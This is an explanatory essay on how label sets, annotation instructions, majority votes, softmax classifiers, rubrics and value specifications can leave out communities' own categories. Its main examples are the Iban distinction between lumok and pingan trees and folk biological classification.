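# Whose Categories Define AI Labels When Communities Classify the World Differently

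## What does it mean for a label to come from someone else's categories?

An AI system that sorts things usually learns from examples that people have already sorted. For instance, people attach names to photographs of trees, and after enough examples the system can name the trees in new photographs. A label is the category that a person or a model attaches to one item of data, such as a photograph, a sentence or a chatbot's answer. Someone has to decide which labels are available before labeling starts. Usually the developer does this or borrows a list from a body of experts. The people whose plants, words or values end up in the data may divide the world differently, and then the labels can't record the distinctions they make.

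Two fruit trees in Borneo make a good first case, because geneticists were able to check the distinction that local people drew.

### Lumok and pingan

*Artocarpus odoratissimus* is a close relative of breadfruit and jackfruit. The Spanish friar Manuel Blanco published the name in 1837, and botanists came to use it for both a tree that people plant in gardens and a similar tree that grows wild in the forest. The Iban, an Indigenous people of Sarawak in Malaysian Borneo, have separate names for the two. *Comparative leaf anatomy between two sister species* (Ruslan, Gardner and Ahmad Puad, 2026) describes lumok as the planted tree, with thick twigs, large leaves and large, sweet, thick-pulped fruit, and pingan as the wild one, with smaller leaves, thinner and less sweet pulp, and often long hairs. The Dusun, in the neighbouring state of Sabah, make the same distinction with their own names,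 according to Mongabay's *Indigenous knowledge settles question of a Bornean tree species* (2022). Malay speakers call both tarap.

| Who is naming | Planted tree | Wild tree |
|---|---|---|
| Iban | lumok | pingan |
| Dusun | timadang | tonggom-onggom |
| Malay speakers | tarap | tarap |
| Botanists before 2022 | *A. odoratissimus* | *A. odoratissimus* |
| Gardner and colleagues, 2022 | *A. odoratissimus* | *A. mutabilis* |

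The botanist Elliot Gardner began fieldwork in Sabah in 2013, believing that the trees belonged to one species and wondering whether the planted ones differed genetically from the wild ones. According to Yarlagadda's *Scientists were baffled by this fruit's quirky biology*, the question changed after his team started collecting in 2017 with two Iban field botanists, Jugah anak Tagi and Salang anak Nyegang, and learned that the Iban treat the trees as two kinds. Postar Miun and Jeisin Jumian, field botanists from Sabah, confirmed that the Dusun do too. All four co-wrote the resulting paper, *Engagement with indigenous people preserves local knowledge and biodiversity alike* (Gardner, Puad and colleagues, 2022).

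For the test, the team used target capture, a method that isolates chosen stretches of DNA from a sample and sequences only those. It works even on broken-up DNA, so the team could compare modern trees with specimens that the Italian botanist Odoardo Beccari collected in the nineteenth century. They also compared microsatellites, short repeated sequences whose length varies between individuals. Lumok and pingan fell into two distinct genetic clusters, and the team concluded that they are sister species, meaning that each is the other's closest relative.

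Planted and wild populations of a single species can also diverge genetically, so the two clusters do not by themselves prove that lumok and pingan are separate species. Where to draw the line between species remains a judgment. Later work on the leaves modestly supports separating them. Ruslan and colleagues found eight to ten layers of a supporting tissue in the midrib of lumok and three or four in pingan, but they had five samples of each tree, all from Sarawak, and they note that growing conditions can alter leaf anatomy.

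Gardner's team revived the name *Artocarpus mutabilis* for the new species. Beccari had published it in 1902, but later botanists had demoted it to a synonym, a superseded name for a species that already has an accepted one. Gardner told Mongabay that an Indigenous name would have been fitting, but that the rules of botanical naming did not allow one in this case.

### What a plant classifier would have learned

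Pl@ntNet, a widely used service that identifies plants from photographs, covers 85,000 species, according to *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). A user submits one or more pictures of a plant and receives a list of species names, the most probable first. The scientific names follow Plants of the World Online, a database run by the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew, in London. Those 85,000 species are the service's label set, the full list of categories an annotator or a model is allowed to use.

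Few developers write such a list themselves, and a decision at the source can spread to other databases. Kew's *About Plants of the World Online* explains that the checklist behind Kew's database also supplies names to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, the Catalogue of Life and World Flora Online. In December 2023, eighteen months after the genetic result, World Flora Online's *Artocarpus odoratissimus* (2023) still listed *A. mutabilis* as a synonym.

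Suppose a developer had trained a classifier on names from that snapshot. Photographs of lumok and pingan would all have carried the label *A. odoratissimus*. Training adjusts a model to give more probability to the name on each photograph and less to every other name, so it would have pushed the model towards the same answer for both trees. Ten thousand more photographs of pingan with that label would only have raised the probability the model gave to *A. odoratissimus* for pingan.

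Better annotators would not have helped either. Pl@ntNet users vote on one another's identifications, and the service weighs each vote by the user's estimated expertise, but a vote has to be for something on the list. *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (2024) describes a dataset of about nine million votes on plants of south-western Europe. It kept only votes for species on Kew's checklist and matched synonyms to the accepted species. If the same two rules were applied to Borneo with the 2023 names, an Iban botanist who entered "pingan" would cast no valid vote. If the botanist entered Beccari's name, *A. mutabilis*, instead, the cleaning step would turn the entry into a vote for *A. odoratissimus*, and the distinction the botanist had made would be lost.

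The usual accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem either. Bourel and colleagues report that Pl@ntNet's first suggestion is right for 88.6% of single test images, drawn at random from the same pool of labelled photographs that the service uses for training. Such a test counts a picture of pingan as correct if the model calls it *A. odoratissimus*. They also tested two outside collections after aligning the species names with Pl@ntNet's own. From one, a worldwide set from the nature-recording platform iNaturalist, they included only observations that they could align. These tests are a reasonable way to measure how well a model uses its list, but they cannot reveal a kind that the list lacks.

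The history of these trees suggests that more data may not be enough to reveal the difference. In a botanical handbook entry, PlantUse's *Artocarpus odoratissimus (PROSEA)*, F.S. dela Cruz reported a comparison from Sarawak in which cultivated trees had twice as many flowers as wild ones and fruit three to six times as heavy. Dela Cruz wondered whether the cultivated tree had double the wild tree's number of chromosome sets. The entry presents all this as variation within one species and lists "pingan" simply as the Iban word for that species. It includes the measurements and one of the two Iban names, but its format called for the local names of a species that botanists had already defined.

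A program that groups similar photographs without labels might do somewhat better. It could well find separate clusters of large and small fruits. But it would probably also find clusters of leaves, bark and unripe fruit, and someone would still have to say which clusters correspond to kinds of tree.

The merger could affect conservation. Gardner told Mongabay that a species without its own name is left off species lists, so nobody assesses it for the Red List of threatened species. The harm is mostly hypothetical for pingan, which is abundant, but less so for other plants because automated identification is used so widely. Pl@ntNet's machine-to-machine service, which lets other programs submit images with no person involved, handled more than 40 million requests in 2025. A forest survey that relied on a merged label would count garden trees as part of the wild population, and nothing in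 the output would reveal the error.

### Lists, taxonomies and ontologies

A label set can be a simple list, while a taxonomy arranges categories by kind, usually in a hierarchy. For example, *A. odoratissimus* belongs to the genus *Artocarpus*, which has about 70 species, and *Artocarpus* belongs to the mulberry family. If a kind is missing from the taxonomy, a broader category does not replace it. Pl@ntNet can also return a genus or a family, but "*Artocarpus*" is correct for both trees and for jackfruit as well.

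An ontology is broader. It is a group's or a system's account of what things exist, what kinds they fall into and how they are related. Before 2022, the botanists' ontology had one tree with a planted and a wild form, while the Iban ontology had two trees. Both groups could agree on a fruit's weight and the length of its hairs and still disagree about how many kinds of tree there were. Gardner describes the Iban as recognising two species, while the US National Science Foundation's *Indigenous Borneans knew a tree was two distinct species* describes them as recognising two varieties of one tree. "Species" and "variety" are ranks in the botanists' taxonomy, and the Iban names by themselves establish only that there are two kinds.

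Finding this out depends on elicitation, which is any procedure for drawing out people's categories, judgments or values, such as an interview, a sorting task or a series of pairwise choices. For example, a researcher could ask an Iban speaker "What do you call *Artocarpus odoratissimus*?", but the wording builds in the botanists' answer about how many kinds there are. If the researcher instead lays out fruit from both trees and asks which of them are the same, the speaker can decide how many kinds there are. Gardner's team used something closer to the second method, learning about the two trees by collecting in the forest alongside people who used the names.

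It also matters who is asked. A knowledge holder is a person whom a community recognises as having, and being responsible for, a body of its knowledge. Tagi and Nyegang plainly knew the trees, and the published accounts describe them as field botanists and co-authors. But neither their skill nor their job titles show whether their communities also hold them responsible for this knowledge, with a say over how others use it.

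### Three ways to disagree about a label

People who disagree about a label may be disagreeing about quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Sometimes two groups share a set of categories and disagree only about which label fits. The Amis and the Yami, two Indigenous peoples of Taiwan, use the names pacilo and cipoho, respectively, for a tree that botanists long misidentified as Pacific breadfruit. A genetic study, *Amis Pacilo and Yami Cipoho*, identified it as *Artocarpus treculianus*, a species botanists already recognised from the Philippines. Because the right label was already available, better photographs, more expert annotators and careful adjudication can help correct this kind of mistake.

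In other cases both sides accept the categories but dispute the boundaries between them. Cybertaxonomy's *Artocarpus odoratissimus* describes a short-haired and a long-haired form of the tree, and a single specimen, from Tarakan, that was more or less intermediate. Someone who accepts both lumok and pingan still has to decide where to put a tree like that. Neither hair length nor habitat is enough to decide, because pingan often but not always has long hairs, and lumok occasionally grows in secondary forest. A sharper definition can help, or annotators can be allowed to record that they are unsure.

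The Iban and the pre-2022 botanists disagreed about which categories exist. The Iban recognized two things where the botanists had only *A. odoratissimus*, so the botanists' list had to change before it could express the Iban view. Choosing a different label from the list or redrawing the boundaries of *A. odoratissimus* would not have been enough. Botanists disagree with each other in this way too. The 1959 classification of the genus treated *A. kemando* and *A. maingayi* as two species, but Cybertaxonomy's *Artocarpus kemando* unites them on the ground that the differences are very small.

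Disputes about existence are also the hardest to notice. When annotators disagree about fit or about a boundary, their votes split, and a developer can see the split. When the category is missing, everyone who wants to take part picks the nearest available label. A hundred Iban annotators shown a picture of pingan, with only the older botanical names to choose from, might all choose *A. odoratissimus*. A developer who takes agreement between annotators as a sign of good data would think these labels were good. A missing category therefore calls for different methods from an ordinary labelling error, and missing categories cause most of the difficulty with using other people's categories.

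### When no test can settle it

In Borneo, genetic evidence eventually supported the Iban and Dusun classification. This makes the case persuasive but also slightly misleading, since it suggests that a community's category becomes valid when scientists confirm it. Victoria Reyes-García, a researcher in Barcelona who had no part in the study, warned in Mongabay against valuing Indigenous knowledge only for what it contributes to science and conservation. If the DNA had shown a single species, Kew's checklist would have had no reason to separate lumok and pingan, but they would still have been different trees to anyone choosing a seedling for the garden, and a label set for growers would still have needed both names. Which categories belong on a list depends partly on what the list is for. Many of the categories that AI developers now collect, such as "harmful" or "respectful", cannot be confirmed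 by a genetic test.

Much of the evidence comes from Indigenous and other local communities because researchers have closely studied how they classify plants, animals and soils, often comparing these classifications kind by kind with scientific ones, and have recorded where the two match and differ. Indigenous peoples have also built institutions to govern data about themselves, and in doing so have developed some working answers to the question of who should decide. The same problem arises for any group whose concepts are missing from a label set, such as patients whose word for an illness matches no diagnosis on a form.

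The categories can also be finer than the labelers' own. If Malay speakers are given a list that has lumok and pingan on it but not tarap, they will have to choose between two names where their own language has one. Some will know the trees well enough to choose correctly. Others will guess, and the dataset will record a distinction that they never made.

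## Where in an AI system do the developer's categories become fixed?

The plant classifier in the Bornean example would have taken its categories from a botanical checklist. Choosing a list is only the first decision that limits what a system can recognise. Someone also writes instructions for the annotators, builds the screen they work on, decides how to combine their answers, picks a rule for training the model and assembles a test. A category can be lost at any of these steps, and the people who handle the next step usually can't tell that it was there.

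### Borrowing categories of people from a dictionary

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. Researchers used it to train the neural network whose success in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning. ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with similar meanings and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. This saved them from drawing up thousands of categories by hand. But WordNet records how people use English, so it reasonably includes insults, which shouldn't be used to label photographs of strangers.

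Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, went through ImageNet's "person" category and found 2,833 subcategories. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) repeats two of her examples. Nothing visible in either photograph could have justified its label: a woman smiling in a bikini was labeled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop", and a young man drinking beer was labeled "alcoholic, boozer, soaker, souse".

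In 2019 ImageNet's own team reviewed the person categories and set out to remove more than half of them as offensive or otherwise unsafe. Removing labels does not help people whose categories were never included. Schmer-Galunder points out that Indigenous American traditions extend personhood to animals and plants. Even with every offensive label removed, an annotator who shared that view would have had no way to record in ImageNet that a bear is a person.

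### What annotators are free to answer

Once a company has chosen its categories, it often sends the data to outside workers to label, with written instructions. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied this work at three online platforms operating in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. Between 2019 and 2021, they collected 210 instruction documents, held 55 interviews with workers, managers and the clients who order the data, and tried some of the tasks themselves.

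In one task for a facial recognition system, workers had to choose the race of the person in a photograph from White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, and Ambiguous. They were to choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. The scheme made no sense to many of the Latin American workers because it reflected how a company in the United States thinks about race. "Ambiguous" did not help much, because choosing it would have recorded doubt even when a worker could easily classify the person in local terms.

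Other documents contained similar assumptions. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and the examples of a "mail truck" were all US Postal Service vehicles. Workers choosing between "Male", "Female" and "Other" were to use "Other" when the box on the image contained no face, so a label that seems to allow for a third gender actually marked errors. Gonzalo, a worker who labelled hate speech, said that the client would not have counted "kick the latinos out" as hateful. Miceli and Posada trace many of these definitions to the list of groups that US law protects, which leaves out economic class, for instance.

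The labels in the instructions usually reappear on the worker's screen as a menu. On all three platforms, workers could neither change the labels nor suggest changes. Some commercial tools let project owners give workers permission to add labels, but workers helped draw up the categories in only one of the many projects that Miceli and Posada observed in Buenos Aires. In that project, on road video, the client asked the workers to invent labels for vehicles but required "neutral Spanish", free of Argentine idiom. The workers and their managers spent a good deal of time debating which words the client would consider neutral.

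Clients have a decent reason for wanting uniform answers. One platform's trainers told new workers that if they labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car would learn the same mistake. A dataset in which every annotator used private categories would be of little use. But under the same controls, disagreement about categories counts as bad work. A machine learning engineer in Germany told the researchers that noise is "what doesn't fit your guidelines". Some instructions included a warning that workers who gave low-quality answers would lose both their pay and their access to the task, and few people working under those terms will argue about what counts as a race.

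Clients sometimes revise a list. One road-scene task at first had no separate label for pedestrians lying down, and the client added one in an update. But someone had to notice the gap first, and Venezuelan workers who noticed one generally had no way to report it. Miceli and Posada's study is good evidence of how clients impose categories, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. They found the platform workers through social media groups and personal introductions, and they studied only one outsourcing company at length.

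### How a vote deletes a category

Several people often label the same item, and someone then has to combine their answers into one. According to Miceli and Posada, who base this on interviews and earlier observations of Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, platforms score workers partly by comparing their answers and treating the most common one as correct. Workers know this, and their online groups circulate guides that help members match the majority. Some instructions similarly required workers to use the dominant meaning of an ambiguous search query unless they had a compelling reason not to, although the dominant meaning in the United States may differ from that in Venezuela.

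A majority vote can remove a category even when every annotator is free to use it. Suppose ten people label 100 photographs of the Bornean trees, 50 of lumok and 50 of pingan, and can type any name they like. Seven are Malay speakers who always write "tarap". The other three are Iban and correctly write "lumok" or "pingan" each time. The vote on every photograph is seven to three, so the merged dataset labels all 100 as "tarap". It contains none of the Iban names, even though they were 30% of the answers and no annotator made a mistake.

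Adding annotators per photograph would make a minority's category even less likely to become the label. Each photograph usually goes to a small panel drawn from a larger pool. If 30% of the pool is Iban, an Iban name wins on a panel of three only when at least two members are Iban, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The probability falls to 16.3% on a panel of five and 7.8% on a panel of eleven. Developers enlarge panels because a larger vote removes more careless errors, but it also removes a minority's category more often.

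The few Iban names that remained would also look like errors. With panels of three, roughly four in five photographs of pingan would be labelled "tarap" and the rest "pingan", and a careful engineer cleaning the data might well change the "pingan" labels to "tarap".

### The arithmetic of a closed list

Suppose now that the labels are final. The usual kind of classifier has a fixed number of classes, K. For each photograph it computes a score for every class, z₁ to z_K, and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

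p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The K probabilities always add up to 1 because the denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators. The classifier divides all of this probability among the listed classes, leaving none for a kind that isn't on the list.

In the example below, a classifier with three classes (*A. odoratissimus*, jackfruit and breadfruit) receives a photograph of pingan. The scores are invented. The last column shows the result if the developer had included pingan as a fourth class and the model had learned to recognise it.

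| Class | Score | e^score | Probability with three classes | Probability with four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A. odoratissimus* | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% | 26.4% |
| Jackfruit | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Breadfruit | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Pingan | 5 | 148.4 | not on the list | 71.8% |

The 93.6% is easy to misread because it is the model's probability that the tree is *A. odoratissimus* assuming it is one of the three, and the output doesn't state that assumption. The figure also doesn't measure how well the photograph matches the winning class. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 8 from all three, which would make the photograph a poor match for every class, would leave the probabilities unchanged. If the three scores were equal, each class would get 33.3%. That would look like uncertainty among three known trees, and an unknown fourth would be only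 one of the possible causes.

Training strengthens the effect. The usual measure of error for one photograph is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. If a picture of pingan is labelled *A. odoratissimus*, a model that gives that name a probability of 93.6% has a loss of 0.066. A model that had detected the difference and gave the name only 50% would have a loss of 0.693, about ten times as high. Because training reduces the loss, it removes the uncertainty that might have alerted someone to the difference.

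Developers know about this weakness of closed lists and have several remedies. The simplest is to withhold an answer when the highest probability falls below some threshold, such as 60%. That would catch the case of equal scores but not the pingan at 93.6%. Another is to add a class for "none of these", but the model then needs examples of it, and in this dataset the pictures of pingan are already filed under *A. odoratissimus*. A developer can also replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, which allows a "no" for every class. But a model trained on thousands of pingans labelled *A. odoratissimus* will output "yes" for that class. Methods that flag unusual images work best on things unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a chair. Pingan would not be unusual here, because the training data would already include many pictures of it under another tree's name.

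### A category with too few examples

Developers sometimes remove a category after it has been added to an official list. In 2020 the agencies that maintain a shared classification of research for Australia and New Zealand created new divisions, the scheme's broadest categories, for Indigenous research. The Australian Research Council said the aim was to recognise this research better. In a 2019 consultation draft from New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, reviewers had reported that the existing scheme badly under-represented Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander, Māori and Pacific Peoples research.

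In the part of the scheme covering fields of research, the new division is called Indigenous Studies. It has twenty groups: six for each of those three bodies of research and two general ones. Its purpose, as quoted in Campus Morning Mail's *Where to file research*, is to "make visible in research the knowledges and methodologies unique to Indigenous peoples".

Dimensions, a large research database run by the company Digital Science, uses a machine learning model to classify publications, grants and patents worldwide under the same scheme. Porter, Hawizy and Hook (2022) explain in *Recategorising research* how they rebuilt the model's training data for the 2020 categories. They began with about 60,000 Australian grants coded by hand under the previous scheme, from 2008. They then applied each grant's code to the publications that resulted from it, which gave them nearly 440,000 examples.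 They got more from journals whose titles name a field, and from universities that donated their own records.

Dimensions' developers could not find enough examples of the Indigenous categories to make a training set, so they left Indigenous research out of the model. They gave two other reasons, that the new categories are quite fine-grained and that they are specific to Australia and New Zealand. Indigenous research in other countries uses different names and refers to different places, so papers from Canada, for example, could not fill the gap. According to Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Fields of Research (FoR) classification system?*, the company dropped the Indigenous Studies division and the "other" categories at the next level down, which reduced the number of divisions from 23 to 22 and groups from 213 to 171.

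This classifier, which does not use softmax, can assign a document several categories or none. It could therefore label a paper on Māori land law as law, history, both or neither. It had no category for Māori research, and the "other" groups where such a paper might have gone had been removed.

Porter and colleagues tested the model on examples held back from the same collection, so, as with the plant classifier, the tests could not reveal the missing categories. They also reported coverage, the share of documents that received at least one category. For journal articles, coverage rose from 77.5% under the old model to 80.7% under the new one, even though a whole division was missing.

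Their reasons are respectable, since a model that had seen only a handful of papers on a narrow field would label new ones badly, and wrong labels might serve Indigenous researchers worse than no labels. But when their earlier methods failed for dozens of other groups, they dealt with the shortage of examples by writing search terms with experts' help and collecting papers that way, which was slow. They might also have tried one broad label for the whole division, which would have needed fewer examples than twenty narrow ones. That would, however, have merged Māori, Pacific and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander research, which the scheme separates by design.

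The old categories partly caused the shortage of labelled examples. People had coded those 60,000 grants under the 2008 scheme, which reviewers found to under-represent Indigenous research. Any new category starts with no labelled examples, so if a developer includes only categories that already have plenty, the model will favour those that earlier coders thought worth recording.

### Do language models escape?

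Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to avoid much of this. They first learn from a huge body of text by predicting each next word or piece of a word from what comes before, so no annotator picks labels from a fixed list. They do have a closed vocabulary of word pieces, and they usually spread a total probability of 1 over it with the same softmax formula. But the pieces can combine into any word, so a model can write both "pingan" and "jackfruit".

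There is a good case that such training even favours learning many ontologies. An Iban botanist and a London taxonomist who write about the same forest will divide it differently, and a model that predicts both texts well has to keep track of both divisions and work out from the context which one applies. The plant classifier's loss went up when it treated pingan as distinct. A language model that reads an Iban account of the forest has a lower loss if it keeps the two trees apart. (Whether models that train on different texts end up with the same concepts anyway is a separate and disputed question.)

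What the model can learn still depends on what people have written down. English dominates the training data, as Schmer-Galunder notes, and people pass on much of their knowledge of plants in speech or never put it into words. Written sources can also merge categories that a community keeps separate. The botanical handbook that gave "pingan" as the Iban word for *A. odoratissimus* is a respectable source, and a model trained on it would have learned that the two names mean the same tree. Text from after the 2022 genetic study includes the correction, so a current model may well distinguish the two trees. It would have learned this from English publications about the Iban distinction, few of which appeared before geneticists took an interest.

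A model can also learn a distinction and rarely use it. Suppose 98% of the passages about these trees treat them as one kind and 2% treat them as two. If nothing in a question points either way, a model that reproduces those proportions will mention two kinds 2% of the time, and a system that always gives its most likely answer will never mention them. Choosing the most likely answer is then much like taking a majority vote among annotators, except that it counts documents instead of annotators' labels.

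In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) found something like this pattern when they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a picture of a tree. People think of trees differently. A botanist may think of the minerals that a tree takes from neighbouring fungi, and a spiritual healer of trees that whisper to one another. It is not obvious whether a picture of a tree should include its roots, or the fungi that link them to other trees. The researchers repeated the request after telling the model that the user was from Iran, and again in Persian. The new pictures had features that the model associated with Iran, but they still showed an isolated trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. Someone who complained that the first tree lacked an Iranian setting would have got a new setting, but no change in what counts as part of a tree.

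The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard 14 questions each, including "What is a human?" Some answers offered biological, cultural and social definitions, but all of them started from a human being as a separate biological individual. Bard described people as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western views, and in general all four chatbots brought up alternatives only when asked. When they did, they named Western schools of thought individually but tended to group others together as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies", though Bard and GPT-4 both mentioned Asase Yaa, the earth mother of Akan cosmology in West Africa.

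Haghighi and colleagues conclude that diverse ontologies can be present in the training data but stay mostly hidden, so adding more diverse data may not be enough. Their evidence fits that conclusion but is thin. They asked each question only once, of chatbots that are now several generations old, and they describe the exercise as a probe rather than an audit. Some of the answers they discuss are the chatbots' own statements about their training data, which are poor evidence because a chatbot cannot look through the text it was trained on. The example of Asase Yaa is better evidence, because that information must have come from the training data.

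The argument that language models learn many ontologies is partly right. These early chatbots could describe categories from several traditions when prompted, which no closed classifier can do, but they rarely used those categories to reason unless prompted. Today's models are far more capable and may have lost some of these habits. A useful test would avoid the word "ontology". A tester could write as a gardener in Sarawak who wants to grow tarap from forest seed, and see whether the model points out that the forest tree may be pingan, a different tree with poorer fruit. Repeating the question many times, in Malay and Iban as well as English, would show whether a good answer was consistent or a fluke. People who know the trees would have to mark the answers.

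Even a model with broad knowledge may run inside software with narrow categories. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a program in which language models play 25 characters in a simulated town. The program selects which memories to give a character by scoring them on relevance, recency and importance, and the language model supplies the importance scores. The developers' example was that breakfast should score low and a break-up high. The program stores only waking events, so a character from a tradition that takes dreams seriously could not remember one. The paragraph that defines each character also stays fixed, even after an event such as a kitchen fire. The developers wrote these categories into the program's code, so training the model on more text would not change them.

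### What graders count

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further on judgments of its answers. People or other models compare the answers or grade them against written criteria (a rubric), and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score higher. Haghighi and colleagues point out that evaluators typically choose from a limited set of responses, so they can't reward an answer outside that set.

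A rubric is a set of labels for the qualities of an answer. A hypothetical rubric awards up to five points each for accuracy, completeness and harmlessness. A user asks how a certain community prepares a healing plant. Answer A gives the full recipe and scores 5, 5 and 5. Answer B describes the plant in general terms and explains that in this community only certain healers may pass on the recipe. It scores 5, 3 and 5. Answer A wins by 15 points to 13, and training pushes the model towards answers like A. The rubric has no criterion for who may share the knowledge, so withholding the recipe counts only as incompleteness. If the developer added a fourth criterion for respecting that restriction, and B scored 5 on it and A scored 0, B would win by 18 to 15.

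Graders who read the rubric generously might still give B credit, for instance by treating a breach of the community's rules as a harm. That makes a rubric more flexible than a menu of plant names, but the result depends on whether the grader thinks of that reading. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers train it on the revisions. This can reduce harmful answers, but Haghighi and colleagues find it unclear whether it could widen a model's ontological assumptions. There is some reason for doubt, since the same model writes and criticises the answers.

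### Five headings for values

Some developers publish the values they want their models to follow. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Mowshowitz (2026) lists the current headings in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*: be faithful to human intent, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency, and act with care.

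These are much looser than a classifier's classes, since one answer can serve all five and their weights do not have to add up to 1. They are also broad. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Many local values could fit that description. The healer's rule about who may share a recipe is plausibly a relevant social norm, so a model that followed the Spec would have reason to give answer B.

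The headings still influence how much a consideration counts and what it counts as. Facilitating human agency, for example, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that Schmer-Galunder discusses, rights and responsibilities belong to interdependent people rather than separate individuals. A user might ask for advice on selling land that, by their community's custom, only the whole family can sell. A model could treat the custom as a circumstance of the user's choice, but the user might reply that the choice was never theirs to make. A duty to a river or to the dead is even harder to place under the headings, because two of the five are explicitly about humans and the others don't specify who can be harmed or cared for.

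OpenAI also removed some headings from the Spec. Earlier versions had whole sections called "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI described the removals as retiring detailed style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The two sides come from broadly the same culture and understand the phrase, but they disagree about how to classify it. OpenAI's view prevails because OpenAI writes the Spec. Developers who build on its models can add instructions within the Spec's limits, and users can add theirs within the limits set by the Spec and the developers.

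Headings alone are weak evidence of how a model behaves, since much depends on the examples and graders that OpenAI uses in training. Mowshowitz judges the new Spec to be similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so the rearrangement may have changed little. The Spec also has a partial safeguard against imposing OpenAI's categories. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines a person's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. A new subsection covers how the model should use the conversation and stored memories to understand what people intend.

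A user can therefore add a category by explaining it, which the annotators in Venezuela could not do. Someone who tells a chatbot that lumok and pingan are different trees can expect it to keep them apart for the rest of the conversation, and perhaps in later ones if it has a memory. But the user has to realise that the explanation is needed, and only people whose categories are missing have to give one.

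## How far do communities' classifications of living things match the scientific one?

A species list can lack a kind of tree that local people name, as with lumok and pingan, but one case doesn't show how common the problem is. If nearly all of a community's names for plants and animals matched scientific species, a developer could start from a list like Kew's and correct the exceptions. Researchers have measured how many names match since the 1960s, and their results range from none to 85%. Much of that variation depends on which organisms they asked about, at what level of detail, and over how large an area.

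### Berlin's ranks

The best-known account of folk classification comes from Brent Berlin, an anthropologist who worked with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language spoken in Chiapas, southern Mexico. Berlin argued that people everywhere sort living things into a shallow hierarchy with the same six ranks. Hunn and Brown (2011), in *Linguistic Ethnobiology*, illustrate most of these ranks with English names.

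| Rank | English example | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | plant, animal | one each, often with no name |
| Life form | tree, bird | usually fewer than ten |
| Intermediate | dogs, coyotes and wolves together | often no everyday name |
| Generic | oak, owl | several hundred |
| Specific | white oak, snowy owl | most generics have none |
| Varietal | coast live oak | rare, mostly valued crops |

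A folk taxon is a named kind of organism in a community's own classification, at any of these ranks. Traditional farming peoples typically name several hundred kinds of plants and several hundred kinds of animals. Most kinds of beetle have no name of their own in most languages, including English.

The generic rank matters most in Berlin's account. People recognise an oak or an owl at a glance, from its whole appearance. Lower ranks more often depend on one simple feature, such as the colour that distinguishes a red rose from other roses. Berlin thought generics were easy to recognise because there are gaps in nature. An owl differs from a duck in its face, feet, call and habits all at once, and no bird falls halfway between them. Peoples who have never met should notice the same gaps, so they should tend to give generic names to the same kinds, and biologists should recognise those kinds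 too. The philosopher David Ludwig calls this position "convergence metaphysics" in *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification*.

Researchers test how closely the classifications match by working out which scientific species each folk taxon covers. In one-to-one correspondence, a folk taxon matches exactly one species. In under-differentiation, a folk taxon covers several species. The Koyukon of inland Alaska know their birds well but do not distinguish the greater scaup from the lesser scaup, two ducks that are hard to tell apart. In over-differentiation, which happens mainly with crops, several folk taxa divide a single species. The Aguaruna of the Peruvian Amazon name more than 60 varieties of manioc. Separate words for a cow and a bull do not count as over-differentiation, because English speakers know that they are the same kind of animal.

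How well the classifications match depends on the scientific list as well as on the local names. Until 2022, the Iban names lumok and pingan over-differentiated a single species, and the Malay name tarap matched that species one to one. After Gardner's team split the species in two, lumok and pingan each matched one species and tarap covered both, although Iban and Malay speakers had not changed their classifications.

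Hunn and Brown describe a similar correction in north-western North America. Indigenous elders on the Columbia Plateau distinguished mamin, whose roots are a favourite food, from sasamit'a, whose roots they thought interested only "groundhogs". The standard guide to the region's plants listed both as one species, but laboratory analysis later showed that they are separate species. So some of the mismatches researchers have recorded are probably mistakes in the scientific list.

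### The case for shared gaps

The biologist Jared Diamond reported in 1966 that 85% of 110 basic bird names used by the Fore of Papua New Guinea each corresponded to exactly one species living in the area. The match is striking because the Fore and European taxonomists had developed their classifications independently. Ludwig and Weiskopf (2019), in *Ethnoontology*, quote Diamond's explanation that the match "reflects the objective reality of the gaps separating sympatric species", meaning species that live in the same place.

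Tzeltal names match less often. Berlin found that 61% of Tzeltal plant generics corresponded to a single species, and Eugene Hunn found that 44% of animal generics did. Invertebrates lowered the animal figure because many Tzeltal names for them closely fit a scientific genus, family or order rather than a single species. When Hunn used an index that accounted for this, agreement rose to 92%.

Both of Hunn's figures describe the same names. The 92% is the better measure of whether Tzeltal speakers and biologists notice similar groups of animals. The 44% is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a list of species would contain the Tzeltal categories.

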